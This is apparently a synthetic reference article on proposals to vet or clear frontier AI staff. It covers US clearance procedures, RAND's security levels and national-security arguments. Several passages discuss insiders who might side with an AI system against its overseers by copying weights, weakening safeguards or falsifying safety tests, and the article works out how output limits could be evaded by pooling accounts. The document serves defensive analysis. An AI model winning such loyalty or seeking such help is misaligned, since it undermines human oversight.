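# Proposals to require government security clearances for frontier AI staff

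## How US security clearances work and why they are proposed for AI staff

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. Since about 2023, researchers, company staff and officials in the United States have proposed that the government clear, or at least vet in a similar way, people at private AI companies who work on frontier models, which are models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. The proposals concern a fairly small group of people, those who can access a model's weights or change how the company trains it. The weights are the learned numbers that hold the model's abilities, and anyone who copies them can run the model. At present the company decides who gets this access. Under the strictest proposals, a government official would decide, and an engineer without a clearance could not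 do the work.

Milder proposals offer companies help with personnel vetting and let them choose whether to take it. Personnel vetting covers any check of a person's background and conduct before or during access to something sensitive, and a clearance is one form of it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, suggests opening the government's vetting programmes more widely to AI developers as a form of voluntary cooperation. It rates the security gained from such cooperation as low, since only firms that choose to take part are covered, but the approach also puts no burden on anyone. The same idea became official policy in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gives the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies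 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Help with personnel vetting is listed alongside threat intelligence and data centre security.

### The spy and the sympathiser

An insider is a person with authorised access who could misuse it. Encryption and firewalls do little against someone whose job requires the password, which is why proponents want to vet staff. But the proposals are aimed at two rather different kinds of insider, and a check that catches one may miss the other.

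One is an ordinary spy, who passes on information he can access, either for a foreign government or for money. A recent case is an example, if the allegations are true. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, whom it accuses of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which colleagues were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was also allegedly in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

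Government investigators look for foreign contacts and outside job offers, so people who want clearances at AI companies can readily cite this case. But five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told the reporters that anybody who could access the company's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects. A company with access that wide would have to vet nearly everyone, and it might do better to narrow the access first.

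The other insider acts from sympathy for AI. Nobody pays or instructs him, but he has come to think that an AI system deserves help against the people who oversee it. Discussions of such insiders often mention successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence. Some eminent technologists have expressed similar views. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), argued in a 2023 talk titled "AI Succession" that a handover from humans to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it rather than fear it. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recounts how Google co-founder Larry Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for worrying about it. This account is second-hand,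 from a conversation at a party, so it is limited evidence of Page's views.

Neither statement calls for breaking an employer's rules, and a person can hold such an opinion without acting on it, just as she can obey a law she thinks is unjust. A successionist employee would be a danger only if she also believed she should side with a particular system now, was willing to break a contract or the law for it, and had access that made her help useful. Most people who find the view attractive in a seminar presumably meet none of these conditions.

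The inference also fails in the other direction. An engineer who is not a successionist, and wants humans to stay in charge forever, may still become convinced that a model is suffering or that her company is about to wrong it by deleting it. She might then copy the weights to a place the company cannot reach. As a security concern, "sympathy for AI" therefore has to mean a conviction that could lead an insider to side with an AI system against its human overseers, whatever her views on the long-run future of humanity.

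Either a sympathiser or a spy could steal model weights. The sympathiser might also weaken a safeguard, falsify a safety test result or keep quiet about a model's misbehaviour, which would be less useful to a foreign intelligence service. The more important difference is that a sympathiser can act alone, while a spy works for someone who meets him, pays him or has leverage over him, and investigators can look for that relationship.

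There is little public evidence for the second figure, the employee who sympathises with an AI system. In the closest familiar case, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly in 2022 that LaMDA, a conversational model, was sentient, and published his exchanges with it. Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality policies, but he had acted openly and did not steal the model. Espionage by employees has a much longer history, in every industry that holds something worth stealing. Sympathisers may have had little time to appear, because systems persuasive enough to win such loyalty are recent. That is a fair reason to consider them, but not yet a reason to think they are common.

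### What the levels mean

US security clearances have three levels, based on the harm that a leak could do. According to *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, a Confidential clearance covers information whose unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security. For Secret the expected harm is "serious damage", and for Top Secret "exceptionally grave damage". Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is a set of closed compartments, mostly for intelligence matters, though it is often mistaken for a fourth level. A person with a Top Secret clearance needs separate admission to each compartment.

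The Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear weapons design, has its own clearances, called Q and L. Q corresponds roughly to Top Secret and also gives access to Restricted Data, the category in which the Atomic Energy Act places nuclear weapons designs and related secrets. L corresponds roughly to Secret and gives much narrower access to Restricted Data. They come up in the AI debate because people who compare model weights to nuclear secrets tend to suggest nuclear clearances too.

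Walsh and colleagues distinguish eligibility, which is the outcome of vetting, from access to particular information. A person with a clearance at any of these levels gets access only if an official also confirms that she needs the information for her duties, a condition known as need-to-know. A Top Secret holder who works on submarines, for example, is not entitled to see files on satellites.

### From sponsor to continuous vetting

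People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency, or a contractor that the government has already cleared, must offer someone a post that needs classified access and sponsor her for it. If the post is at a private firm, the government must also clear the company, which it does only when an agency or an existing contractor has classified work to give it. The company must report foreign ownership, control or influence. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC (2026), the committee in which officials and cleared contractors discuss the industrial security programme, an industry member complained that one question on the reporting form, about agreements with foreign persons, takes months of internal coordination to answer. An AI company with customers, investors and research partners in dozens of countries would face that question immediately.

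The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, which for decades has been Standard Form 86 (SF-86). Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024) reported that the White House budget office had approved a replacement, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, in November 2023, to merge the SF-86 with the forms for less sensitive federal jobs. The rollout only began in earnest in 2026. An official told NISPPAC that the new form had gone to 2,500 users in late February for their five-yearly updates. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs vetting reform, gives April as the start and counts a little over 300 completed forms in the third quarter of the fiscal year. The Council wants the new form in use for every kind of vetting by September 2027, so an AI engineer whom an agency sponsored in late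 2026 would most likely still fill in the SF-86.

After a first screening against credit, identity, citizenship and law-enforcement records, some agencies let the applicant start work on an interim clearance, which they can withdraw at any time. Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, by a former executive at the CIA and the National Security Agency, discusses the interim Top Secret and SCI access that President Trump authorised in January 2025 for up to six months. The author accepts that a new administration cannot leave posts empty while investigators work, but he objects when the temporary access continues and the investigation does not follow. AI companies racing to release models would surely press for interim access too, and they would then be relying on the first screening alone.

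The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95 per cent of background investigations, according to Walsh and colleagues. The investigator checks the questionnaire against records and, for more sensitive posts, interviews the applicant. The former CIA executive says the investigation may cover employment history, finances, foreign contacts, travel, criminal conduct, drug use and other personal circumstances, with interviews of employers, neighbours, friends and family. Its depth depends on the tier. Under the older five-tier scheme, a Secret or L clearance requires a Tier 3 investigation, and Top Secret, SCI or Q requires Tier 5. The government is now reducing the five tiers to three. The Council reports that in April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and that every other investigating agency should follow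 by the end of fiscal year 2027.

In the next step, adjudication, an official weighs the findings and grants or denies eligibility. The Director of National Intelligence, acting as Security Executive Agent (the head of clearance policy), set the rules in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), better known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). The directive has 13 lettered guidelines, each listing conditions that may count against an applicant and circumstances that may excuse those conditions.

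| Letter | Guideline | Letter | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Allegiance to the United States | H | Drug Involvement and Substance Misuse |
| B | Foreign Influence | I | Psychological Conditions |
| C | Foreign Preference | J | Criminal Conduct |
| D | Sexual Behavior | K | Handling Protected Information |
| E | Personal Conduct | L | Outside Activities |
| F | Financial Considerations | M | Use of Information Technology |
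| G | Alcohol Consumption | | |

The adjudicator makes an overall common-sense judgement about whether the person is an acceptable risk, rather than adding up points across this list. SEAD 4 calls this the whole-person concept and requires the adjudicator to consider all available and reliable information, favourable and unfavourable. For any troubling conduct, the adjudicator considers nine factors, including how serious and recent it was, the person's age at the time, their motive, whether they have changed since, how exposed it leaves them to pressure, and how likely they are to do it again. A debt from a medical emergency ten years ago and a gambling debt from last spring are both financial considerations, but they will usually lead to different results.

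Officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so the applicant bears the risk of an unclear file. Concerns under one guideline can be enough for a refusal, even without a recent incident or a recurring pattern. An official who considers the risk manageable may recommend approval with conditions or a warning. Agencies differ in what they will tolerate, as Walsh and colleagues point out, and some add their own polygraph or psychological examination.

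Few applicants fail. The director of the Pentagon's hearings and appeals office told NISPPAC that 98 per cent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. People with an obvious problem often never apply, and sponsors have little reason to put them forward, so the high pass rate does not prove that the screening is loose. The figure also does not measure how many of the people cleared later turn out to be bad risks, which is what anyone considering clearances for AI staff would most want to know.

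The process under SEAD 4 depends on applicants to supply relevant information about their background and character, and SEAD 4 treats deliberate falsehood or refusal to cooperate as a serious concern in itself. Investigators can use records and interviews to check much of what an applicant reports about money, travel and arrests, but these methods are less effective at revealing beliefs she leaves out.

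A successful applicant must sign a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312 (SF-312), before she sees classified information. She agrees not to reveal classified information to anyone who isn't authorized to receive it, and the obligation lasts for life unless the government releases her from it. Access therefore requires eligibility, a signed agreement and a need to know the information.

Vetting continues for as long as the clearance lasts. The government used to reinvestigate each holder every five to ten years, so problems that arose between reviews could go unnoticed. Continuous vetting replaces this with automated checks. Walsh and colleagues list seven categories that the system covers: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records, and a last category that varies by agency. Holders must also report certain changes in their own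 lives and worrying behaviour in colleagues. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended periodic reinvestigations for contractor staff in April 2026 and requires a new questionnaire every five years at every clearance level. The Department of Energy, according to its representative at NISPPAC, now reinvestigates only when continuous vetting raises an alert. Periodic reinvestigation has ended for cleared staff, but the Council is still enrolling people in public-trust posts, which carry no clearance, in continuous vetting.

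The guidelines themselves, SEAD 4, seem not to have changed. The Council's report for the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 describes new forms, new tiers and the end of reinvestigations, but mentions no revision of SEAD 4. An applicants' guide by RAND (2026) describes vetting as of that year, and a companion guide from the same series refers readers to SEAD 4 for the full guidelines. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* page, an archived list of directives, marks the polygraph directive as revised in September 2020 and shows no revision for SEAD 4, though an archived list is poor evidence about recent months. In June 2026 the federal personnel office issued a new rule on suitability, but this concerns the separate judgement of whether someone is fit for government employment at all. An AI engineer applying today would therefore be assessed under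 criteria from 2017, when few officials had any reason to consider whether an applicant might be loyal to an AI system.

### Why a clearance does not reach a private company's weights

All the steps above depend on there being classified information to protect. SEAD 4 defines that information by reference to Executive Order 13526 and the Atomic Energy Act. The executive order allows officials to classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. Model weights normally meet none of these conditions if a company trained them with its own money, on its own or rented computers, for sale to the public. Such weights have the same legal status as other commercial software, even though they may be among the most valuable and dangerous files in the country.

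If a model's weights are not classified, nobody can have a need-to-know in the required sense. An agency then has no grounds to sponsor an engineer who works with them, and she cannot begin the clearance process without a sponsor. A company therefore could not get clearances for all the staff who handle its weights just by offering to pay for them.

Some AI staff hold clearances because their employers do classified work for the government. This changes very little for the companies' commercial models. A clearance concerns access to government secrets. It gives the holder no special right to model weights, and the company can give uncleared staff the same access. The nondisclosure agreement that clearance holders sign, SF-312, covers classified information, so an engineer who copied unclassified weights to a rival would not violate it, though she might well commit a crime under trade-secret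 law.

SEAD 4 also covers anyone in a "sensitive position", meaning one whose occupant could cause a material adverse effect on national security, whether or not the work involves classified information. An engineer who can copy a frontier model's weights would seem to fit that description, but the position must also be "within or in support of an agency". Someone who trains a chatbot for the general public therefore does not qualify, however much damage they could do, though staff on a Pentagon contract might.

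Nuclear law offers a more useful comparison. The Department of Energy's rule adopting SEAD 4 applies the guidelines to access to special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium) as well as to classified matter. US law therefore already includes something very like a clearance for handling a dangerous material, where the danger is not only in what the handler learns. Model weights are arguably closer to this material than to an ordinary secret, since a thief can use them without understanding them. The nuclear rule shows that such a requirement is possible, but the department's authority over nuclear material comes from an act of Congress, and no equivalent act exists for AI.

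Proposals for clearing AI staff differ mainly in how they deal with the fact that clearances cover access to classified information, while model weights are unclassified. A mandatory scheme needs either a way to classify the weights or a new law that requires vetting for an unclassified asset. A company that agreed to develop a model for the government on classified terms would solve this by contract, but only for that model. Voluntary schemes avoid the problem. The partnerships under NSPM-11, for example, don't need classified weights because they offer assistance with vetting and do not promise anyone a clearance.

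Using clearance terms in AI security policy sometimes obscures how much of the clearance system is missing. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, describes a provision in an intelligence authorisation bill for an "AI Security Playbook" that would cover clearance adjudications, the protection of model weights and measures against insider threats. The site takes the resemblance to clearance policy as a sign that AI security requires the same tools. It may, but a playbook is guidance, and would not give a private company an adjudicator or make any of its staff eligible for adjudication.

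A last way around the gap is for companies to apply clearance criteria in their own checks, without requiring a government clearance. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in July 2026, proposes that companies match the depth of each check to the harm that a person's access could allow. Most staff would face only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who work with unreleased models, or who test models for weapons-related abilities, would also face a review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move a model's raw weights or disable its safeguards would answer a detailed questionnaire, undergo continuous vetting and have their cases judged on factors adapted from SEAD 4.

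This is the most workable of the ideas so far because it requires no change in the status of the weights, though the company would have to judge staff without government records unless officials agreed to help. It is clearly aimed at insiders with foreign ties or money problems, since the article picks out foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability from the 13 guidelines. An engineer who acted alone, out of concern for the model, could pass all three.

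## What RAND recommends for people with access to model weights

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. These included investing in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights. This meant giving access only to people whose jobs required it, and running a detection programme as good as the one that protected their most valuable trade secrets. The commitments did not mention background checks or clearances, and each company could decide what a good programme looked like.

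*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), whose first author is the security researcher Sella Nevo, supplied much of the missing detail. According to Mitch and colleagues, it is among the standards behind the security frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have published. The RAND team interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but only two of them specialized in insider threats, so the report's advice about staff draws on less specialist opinion than its advice about hacking.

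### Five kinds of attacker and five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five categories by their resources and skill, from amateurs to the few operations that the most capable states prioritize. Each category can do everything the one below it can. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a company needs to stop the matching category of attacker. Each level has a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures that experts thought would achieve it and includes all the measures from the levels below. RAND presents the benchmarks as guidance, not as a mandatory standard.

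| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds for staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Regular training, fake phishing emails as a test, access for relevant employees only |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Background checks for all, screening every six months for people with access, caps on their number |
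| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A two-tier insider-threat programme and occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, physical protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

RAND's security benchmarks don't address insiders until SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish (2024) guessed that most leading AI companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. His guess was informed by his work on Anthropic's security team until 2022, but it dates from February 2024 and is now old. If he was right, most of these companies had not yet fully reached the first level that addresses insiders.

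The framework covers only the theft or copying of weights, so it leaves out the sabotage of safeguards and safety tests that a sympathiser might attempt. Some SL3 measures, such as requiring at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, would make such sabotage harder. But RAND chose them to prevent theft, and a company could in principle meet every benchmark and still have done little about sabotage.

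### How an attacker would use an employee

RAND lists 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine groups. One group, "human intelligence", covers attacks that work by influencing people. Attackers can bribe or persuade an employee, threaten the employee or their family, or train an agent who then applies for a job. They can also target the company as a whole, for example by investing in it and using that position to demand access, or by getting its executives to grant access knowingly. Staff vetting does not address these last two methods, which is why the SL4 benchmark also includes vetting of investors.

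Extortion often starts with a small request. An attacker might persuade someone to copy a single file by claiming it is unimportant, then reveal that it was very important and threaten to report them unless they continue. A background check done before the first request would have found nothing. Planted candidates are also hard to catch, because a patient intelligence service can prepare someone with the right degrees and a clean record. Many organisations select people on similar criteria, so the service can send an agent it trained years ago for a different target.

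The most important point for AI companies is that a foreign agent can recruit an employee without saying who he is or what he wants. He doesn't have to win the employee over to a foreign cause, because he can pretend to be anyone and choose a story that fits the employee's convictions. In RAND's example, an employee thinks AI progress should be slower, and the attacker offers a scheme that would supposedly slow it down. He could also pose as a campaigner for AI welfare and approach an engineer who fears that her company is mistreating a model.

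In such a case, the spy and the sympathiser are no longer separate problems, because the engineer believes she is acting on her conscience while a foreign intelligence service gets the weights. If an investigator asked about her foreign contacts, she might honestly say she had none, because she would not know about the one she had.

People have spied out of political conviction before. Cuba recruited Ana Montes because she opposed US policy towards Central America, and she spied for well over a decade from inside the US intelligence community, where staff hold clearances. She knew whom she was working for, so her case did not involve a recruiter with a false identity. We also can't infer from one case how often clearances fail to stop people like her.

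There are two reasons for caution about this part of the report. The experts mostly agreed on how feasible ordinary hacking is, but their estimates for human intelligence operations varied widely. Also, a large share of insider risk comes from employees' honest mistakes, which background checks won't prevent.

### Checks and caps at SL3

At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. This is far more frequent than the government's old reinvestigations of clearance holders. The benchmark doesn't specify what the screening should include or which findings should lead to someone losing access. Instead, RAND refers companies to government guides on insider threats, including one from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Two companies could therefore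 both claim to follow the benchmark while running very different checks.

The programme also relies on colleagues to report concerns. RAND cites a Defense Department study of people convicted of taking information from their employers. In almost 40 per cent of cases, somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, which is a good reason to make reporting easy. But in most cases nobody is known to have noticed anything, and the study could only include people who were caught.

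The caps on access are more specific than anything in the benchmark about checks. They depend on what a person can do with the weights:

- Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, through a connection that limits how much data can come out.
- Up to 50 may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network in a room where no storage devices go in or out.
- Up to 20 may make copies, and each copy needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive.

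Everyone else uses a narrower interface, such as one that accepts text and returns text. People within the caps must renew their permissions periodically.

The output limit is useful because it makes theft very slow. RAND suggests that a researcher might get a quota of one gigabyte a month. Some frontier models already took up a terabyte or more in 2024, and a single thief with this quota would need about 1,000 months, or more than 80 years, to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND advises companies to assume that a useful copy could be at least ten times smaller, because compressed weights still work fairly well and part of a model may be enough. At a tenth of the size, the theft would still take about eight years, which is too long for most purposes.

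The limit is weaker against a group. Fifty researchers, RAND's example number of accounts, could together extract the smaller copy in two months. The example quota is also inconsistent with RAND's suggestion elsewhere that total output per year should stay below one per cent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes a year, but 50 full quotas would allow 600. To meet the overall limit, a company would have to set the quota much lower or give it to far fewer people.

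Whatever the exact numbers, an output limit works without anyone knowing what an employee believes, so it hinders a lone sympathiser as much as a lone spy.

The experts particularly disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts that number drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND argues that tighter interfaces ease the conflict, because more people can then work with a model safely. The number also matters for vetting, since investigating 50 people thoroughly is much less work than investigating several thousand.

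### Nuclear-style checks at SL4 and SL5

In its SL4 benchmark, RAND recommends a programme for everyone who can use the company's internal network or code that matches the National Insider Threat Policy, which the US government requires for the handling of classified data. For people with direct access to the weights, it recommends something like the Personnel Reliability Program, through which the Defense Department selects and monitors people who work with nuclear weapons. This would include some monitoring of employees, which a company can set up itself, and, "if possible", support from counterintelligence agencies, which would have to agree to provide it.

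SL4 also includes occasional integrity tests. RAND recommends them because at least some have deterred misconduct, but says it is unclear how well the different kinds of test predict behaviour. The tests are therefore a weak way to identify untrustworthy people, and perhaps more useful as a deterrent.

Other measures make it harder for a few people to act alone. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that several people can see and block them. At the same level, one or two people cannot enter the protected area without further approval. At SL5, nobody may interact with the system unless other authorised staff are present.

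None of RAND's five benchmarks requires employees to hold government clearances. RAND instead recommends that the company vet them. The closest measure to a clearance is at SL5, where "any system that contains or has access to the weights" should have protection equivalent to that required for Top Secret/SCI information. The specification RAND cites for this covers the construction of secure rooms, and government accreditation is not necessary under the benchmark.

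RAND does not extend the comparison to staff clearances, and no company could introduce them alone. A supporter of clearances could reasonably argue that real equivalence would have to include the people. In government, a person without the right clearance cannot work unescorted in such a room, and the nuclear weapons programme also takes only people whom the government has investigated.

The experts also disagreed much more about the upper security levels than the lower ones. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

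### The proposal for a national sprint

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's essay in a collection from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes what that help might look like. It proposes a two-to-three-year government effort to develop the tools for SL5. Nevo wants the country to have these tools ready in case it needs them, and leaves open whether companies would later adopt them voluntarily, in return for a reward, or because the law required it.

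Nevo proposes that CISA and DCSA develop a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems, one that balances security against the speed of hiring. He accepts that this may require changes to the law, including exceptions to employment law, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, as a precedent. This goes further than the 2024 report, in which the company did the checking and government agencies mostly supplied guides. He discusses clearances only separately from this screening, suggesting that the government speed them up for key people in the industry so that agencies can share classified information about threats with them.

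Other parts of the plan also address threats from insiders. Nevo wants interfaces to the weights that prevent any one person from copying or modifying them. Preventing modification partly addresses sabotage. Government teams would test companies' defences every quarter, sometimes using an employee's credentials to imitate a rogue insider. Staff would have a clear way to contact the authorities if somebody threatened them. The government would also own a highly secure data centre, open only to vetted people needed to run it.

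The essay leaves open the hard parts of the screening process, including what would disqualify someone and who would decide. CISA may also struggle to take on new work for AI companies without more money. Mitch and colleagues report that government efficiency reviews in early 2025 shrank its red team, which tests defences by simulating attacks, although that is a different job from screening staff.

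### Three kinds of government help

Mitch and colleagues consider four approaches to AI security. Three rely on common security standards, set by a new law, by conditions for selling to the federal government, or by an industry certification scheme. The fourth is voluntary cooperation, which includes government help with vetting. The researchers suggest that an industry scheme might take many of its requirements from the 2024 report, so the report's checks and caps could become binding on companies that choose to join. Those companies would still not need cleared staff.

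The government could help with vetting in three ways. The most thorough is a full clearance, through DCSA, for researchers in sensitive roles. Applicants would go through the usual questionnaire and investigation, and a government adjudicator would decide whether they were eligible for classified information, though the company would still decide who could use its weights. Only US citizens could apply, which rules out many of the people who build frontier models.

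A clearance requires some classified information to share, which could be intelligence about threats. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could clear vetted staff at AI companies so that it can give them such intelligence. The alternative is to share a "tearline", a declassified summary that leaves out sensitive sources. Clearances allow closer cooperation, but the people who hold them can share less with their colleagues and need access to a specially secured room, which newer companies may not have. Sharing intelligence would be a good reason to clear a company's head of security, but a weaker reason to clear an engineer who trains models and doesn't need intelligence reports.

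Another possibility is a tailored investigation that does not lead to a clearance. Its main advantage is that it could cover foreign nationals, but the government would need new legal authority. The person being investigated would presumably provide much the same personal information as a clearance applicant. Investigators would report their findings, and the company would decide whether to grant access unless the new law gave that decision to an official. Since Congress would be writing new rules, it could also choose questions that suit AI work better than the current guidelines do.

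The lightest form is a check of names against government databases, like the screening transport workers already undergo. The company would submit names and identifying details, the government would answer pass or fail, and the company would act on the answer. This could cover a large workforce at little cost. But a pass would mean only that the databases held nothing against that person, and a company given only a fail could not judge how serious the problem was.

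Both kinds of investigation would also create files valuable to the people they are meant to keep out. RAND notes that hackers based in China stole tens of millions of SF-86 records from the federal personnel office, using a credential taken from a subcontractor. As Ladish points out, the form covers debts, relationships and foreign contacts, which is much of what a blackmailer would want to know. Similar files on the few hundred people with access to frontier weights would be an obvious target.

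Mitch and colleagues warn that such vetting may miss risks other than espionage and terrorism. For instance, a name check can only find people the government already has a reason to record.

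## The national-security argument for clearing AGI researchers

RAND's advice would suit any company that owns a very valuable file. Other writers want cleared staff for a larger reason, which is that they expect AI to become the most important weapon in the world. They are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does at least as well as people at every kind of mental work, and of the far more capable superintelligence that they expect to follow it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

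1. AGI would give decisive military power to the state that controls it.
2. A single insider could steal or sabotage a model, or give away the methods behind it.
3. Private companies will not pay for enough protection.
4. The government should therefore vet the people who build AGI as it vets weapons scientists.

The best-known version is *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently lost his job at OpenAI. He accepts all three premises and the conclusion. Other writers accept most of the premises but draw a different conclusion, sometimes a very different one.

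### Who holds which premise

Aschenbrenner calls AGI "the most powerful weapon mankind has ever created" and thinks its secrets deserve the same protection as the blueprints of a new bomber. Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, agree in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They interviewed more than 100 specialists over 12 months and expect superintelligence to bring a "decisive, and possibly permanent strategic advantage" to whoever first builds and controls it.

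The idea also has support from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The top recommendation in its 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also accepts the military premise but opposes a national project of this kind. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state came close to dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage its project before it was finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

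The military premise is a forecast, and the case for drastic measures depends partly on how soon it is expected to come true. A reply to Aschenbrenner in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, disputes that AGI was about three years away. It warns that people who believe in such a short deadline can justify nearly anything, including keeping out foreign researchers who could help make AI safe. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the doubt about timing is now less persuasive than the warning about researchers.

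The second premise covers the theft of model weights and of what Aschenbrenner calls algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a company train a better model with the same computing power. He estimates that these secrets could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight might make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

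RAND's output limits could make copying weights very slow, but they can't stop a researcher from sharing what they remember. This is the best reason in any of these texts for checking people as well as restricting files.

Some of the other evidence concerns weaknesses that a company can fix more simply, without investigating anyone's background. Aschenbrenner cites the indictment of a Google engineer who allegedly pasted source code into a notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that managers left two security holes open for months, which together made it possible to reach and extract the company's most valuable weights.

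The claims about China are much bolder. During research for Gladstone's 2024 action plan, insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. One described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". In 2025 Harris and Harris wrote that all the leading US labs were "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. They describe plausible methods, such as limiting medical care for an employee's relatives in China until she cooperates. But their sources are mostly anonymous and they blacked out many passages before publication, so outsiders cannot check how widespread the problem is.

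Aschenbrenner explains the third premise as a tragedy of the commons. If strict security slows a company's research by 10 per cent, the company falls behind its competitors, while much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid strict security, even if the country would be better off if they all accepted the delay. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says such delays would arise because researchers would have to wait for permission to run experiments, would lose access to their workspaces after false alarms and could not run some experiments at all.

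Companies still stand to lose a lot from theft. Aschenbrenner points out that trading firms keep their secrets even though an employee could destroy a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor. They do so without government clearances for their traders. He thinks AI companies could protect their secrets equally well from ordinary economic espionage, but would need the government's help against a determined state.

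Even if companies do spend too little on security, this does not show that they need cleared staff. The government could require every company to meet the same security standard, so that none would fall behind its competitors by complying. The third premise supports some kind of public intervention, but the case for clearances depends on what they add.

### Clearances, vetting or secrecy

Only Aschenbrenner clearly asks for government clearances in the ordinary sense. He wants clearances and "extreme personnel vetting" for research staff, with regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. They would all work in secure rooms like those used by intelligence agencies, and cleared staff would run the data centres. He admits he is not an expert on clearances and offers the list only as examples of what might be necessary.

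He also thinks that only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough, although thousands have access to important secrets. If he is right, a company could limit the most intrusive checks to a small group. But government involvement appeals to him partly because the government can threaten leakers with prison. Clearance rules would add that threat only if officials first classified the research.

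Harris and Harris want to clear everyone who works on a national superintelligence project, but not through the existing system. Officials told them that the Top Secret process is too slow and misses useful information, such as dark-web data, advertising data from phones and records in foreign languages. They suggest having private firms carry out the checks, with an executive order allowing the government to certify the results. The order would also protect companies from wrongful-dismissal suits if they fired people who failed the checks.

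They say the contractors who staff data centres don't need formal clearances. Their proposal amounts to strict, government-approved personnel vetting. It would also have to cover many foreigners because, according to a senior researcher at one lab who spoke to them, well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad. They therefore want to expand Limited Access Authorization, which lets some non-citizens see a limited range of classified information.

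Hendrycks and colleagues ask for less than a clearance requirement. They want the government to help companies vet their own staff, and they oppose the mass removal of staff who could not get a clearance.

The Commission's recommendation covers funding, contracts and priority for supplies, and does not mention staff clearances. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch. The project could still lead to a clearance requirement, because existing rules would require clearances for staff assigned to any contracts that involved classified work.

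| Proponent | What they ask for | Whom it would cover | Insider threat they name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Government clearances and extreme vetting | Research and data centre staff | Foreign espionage |
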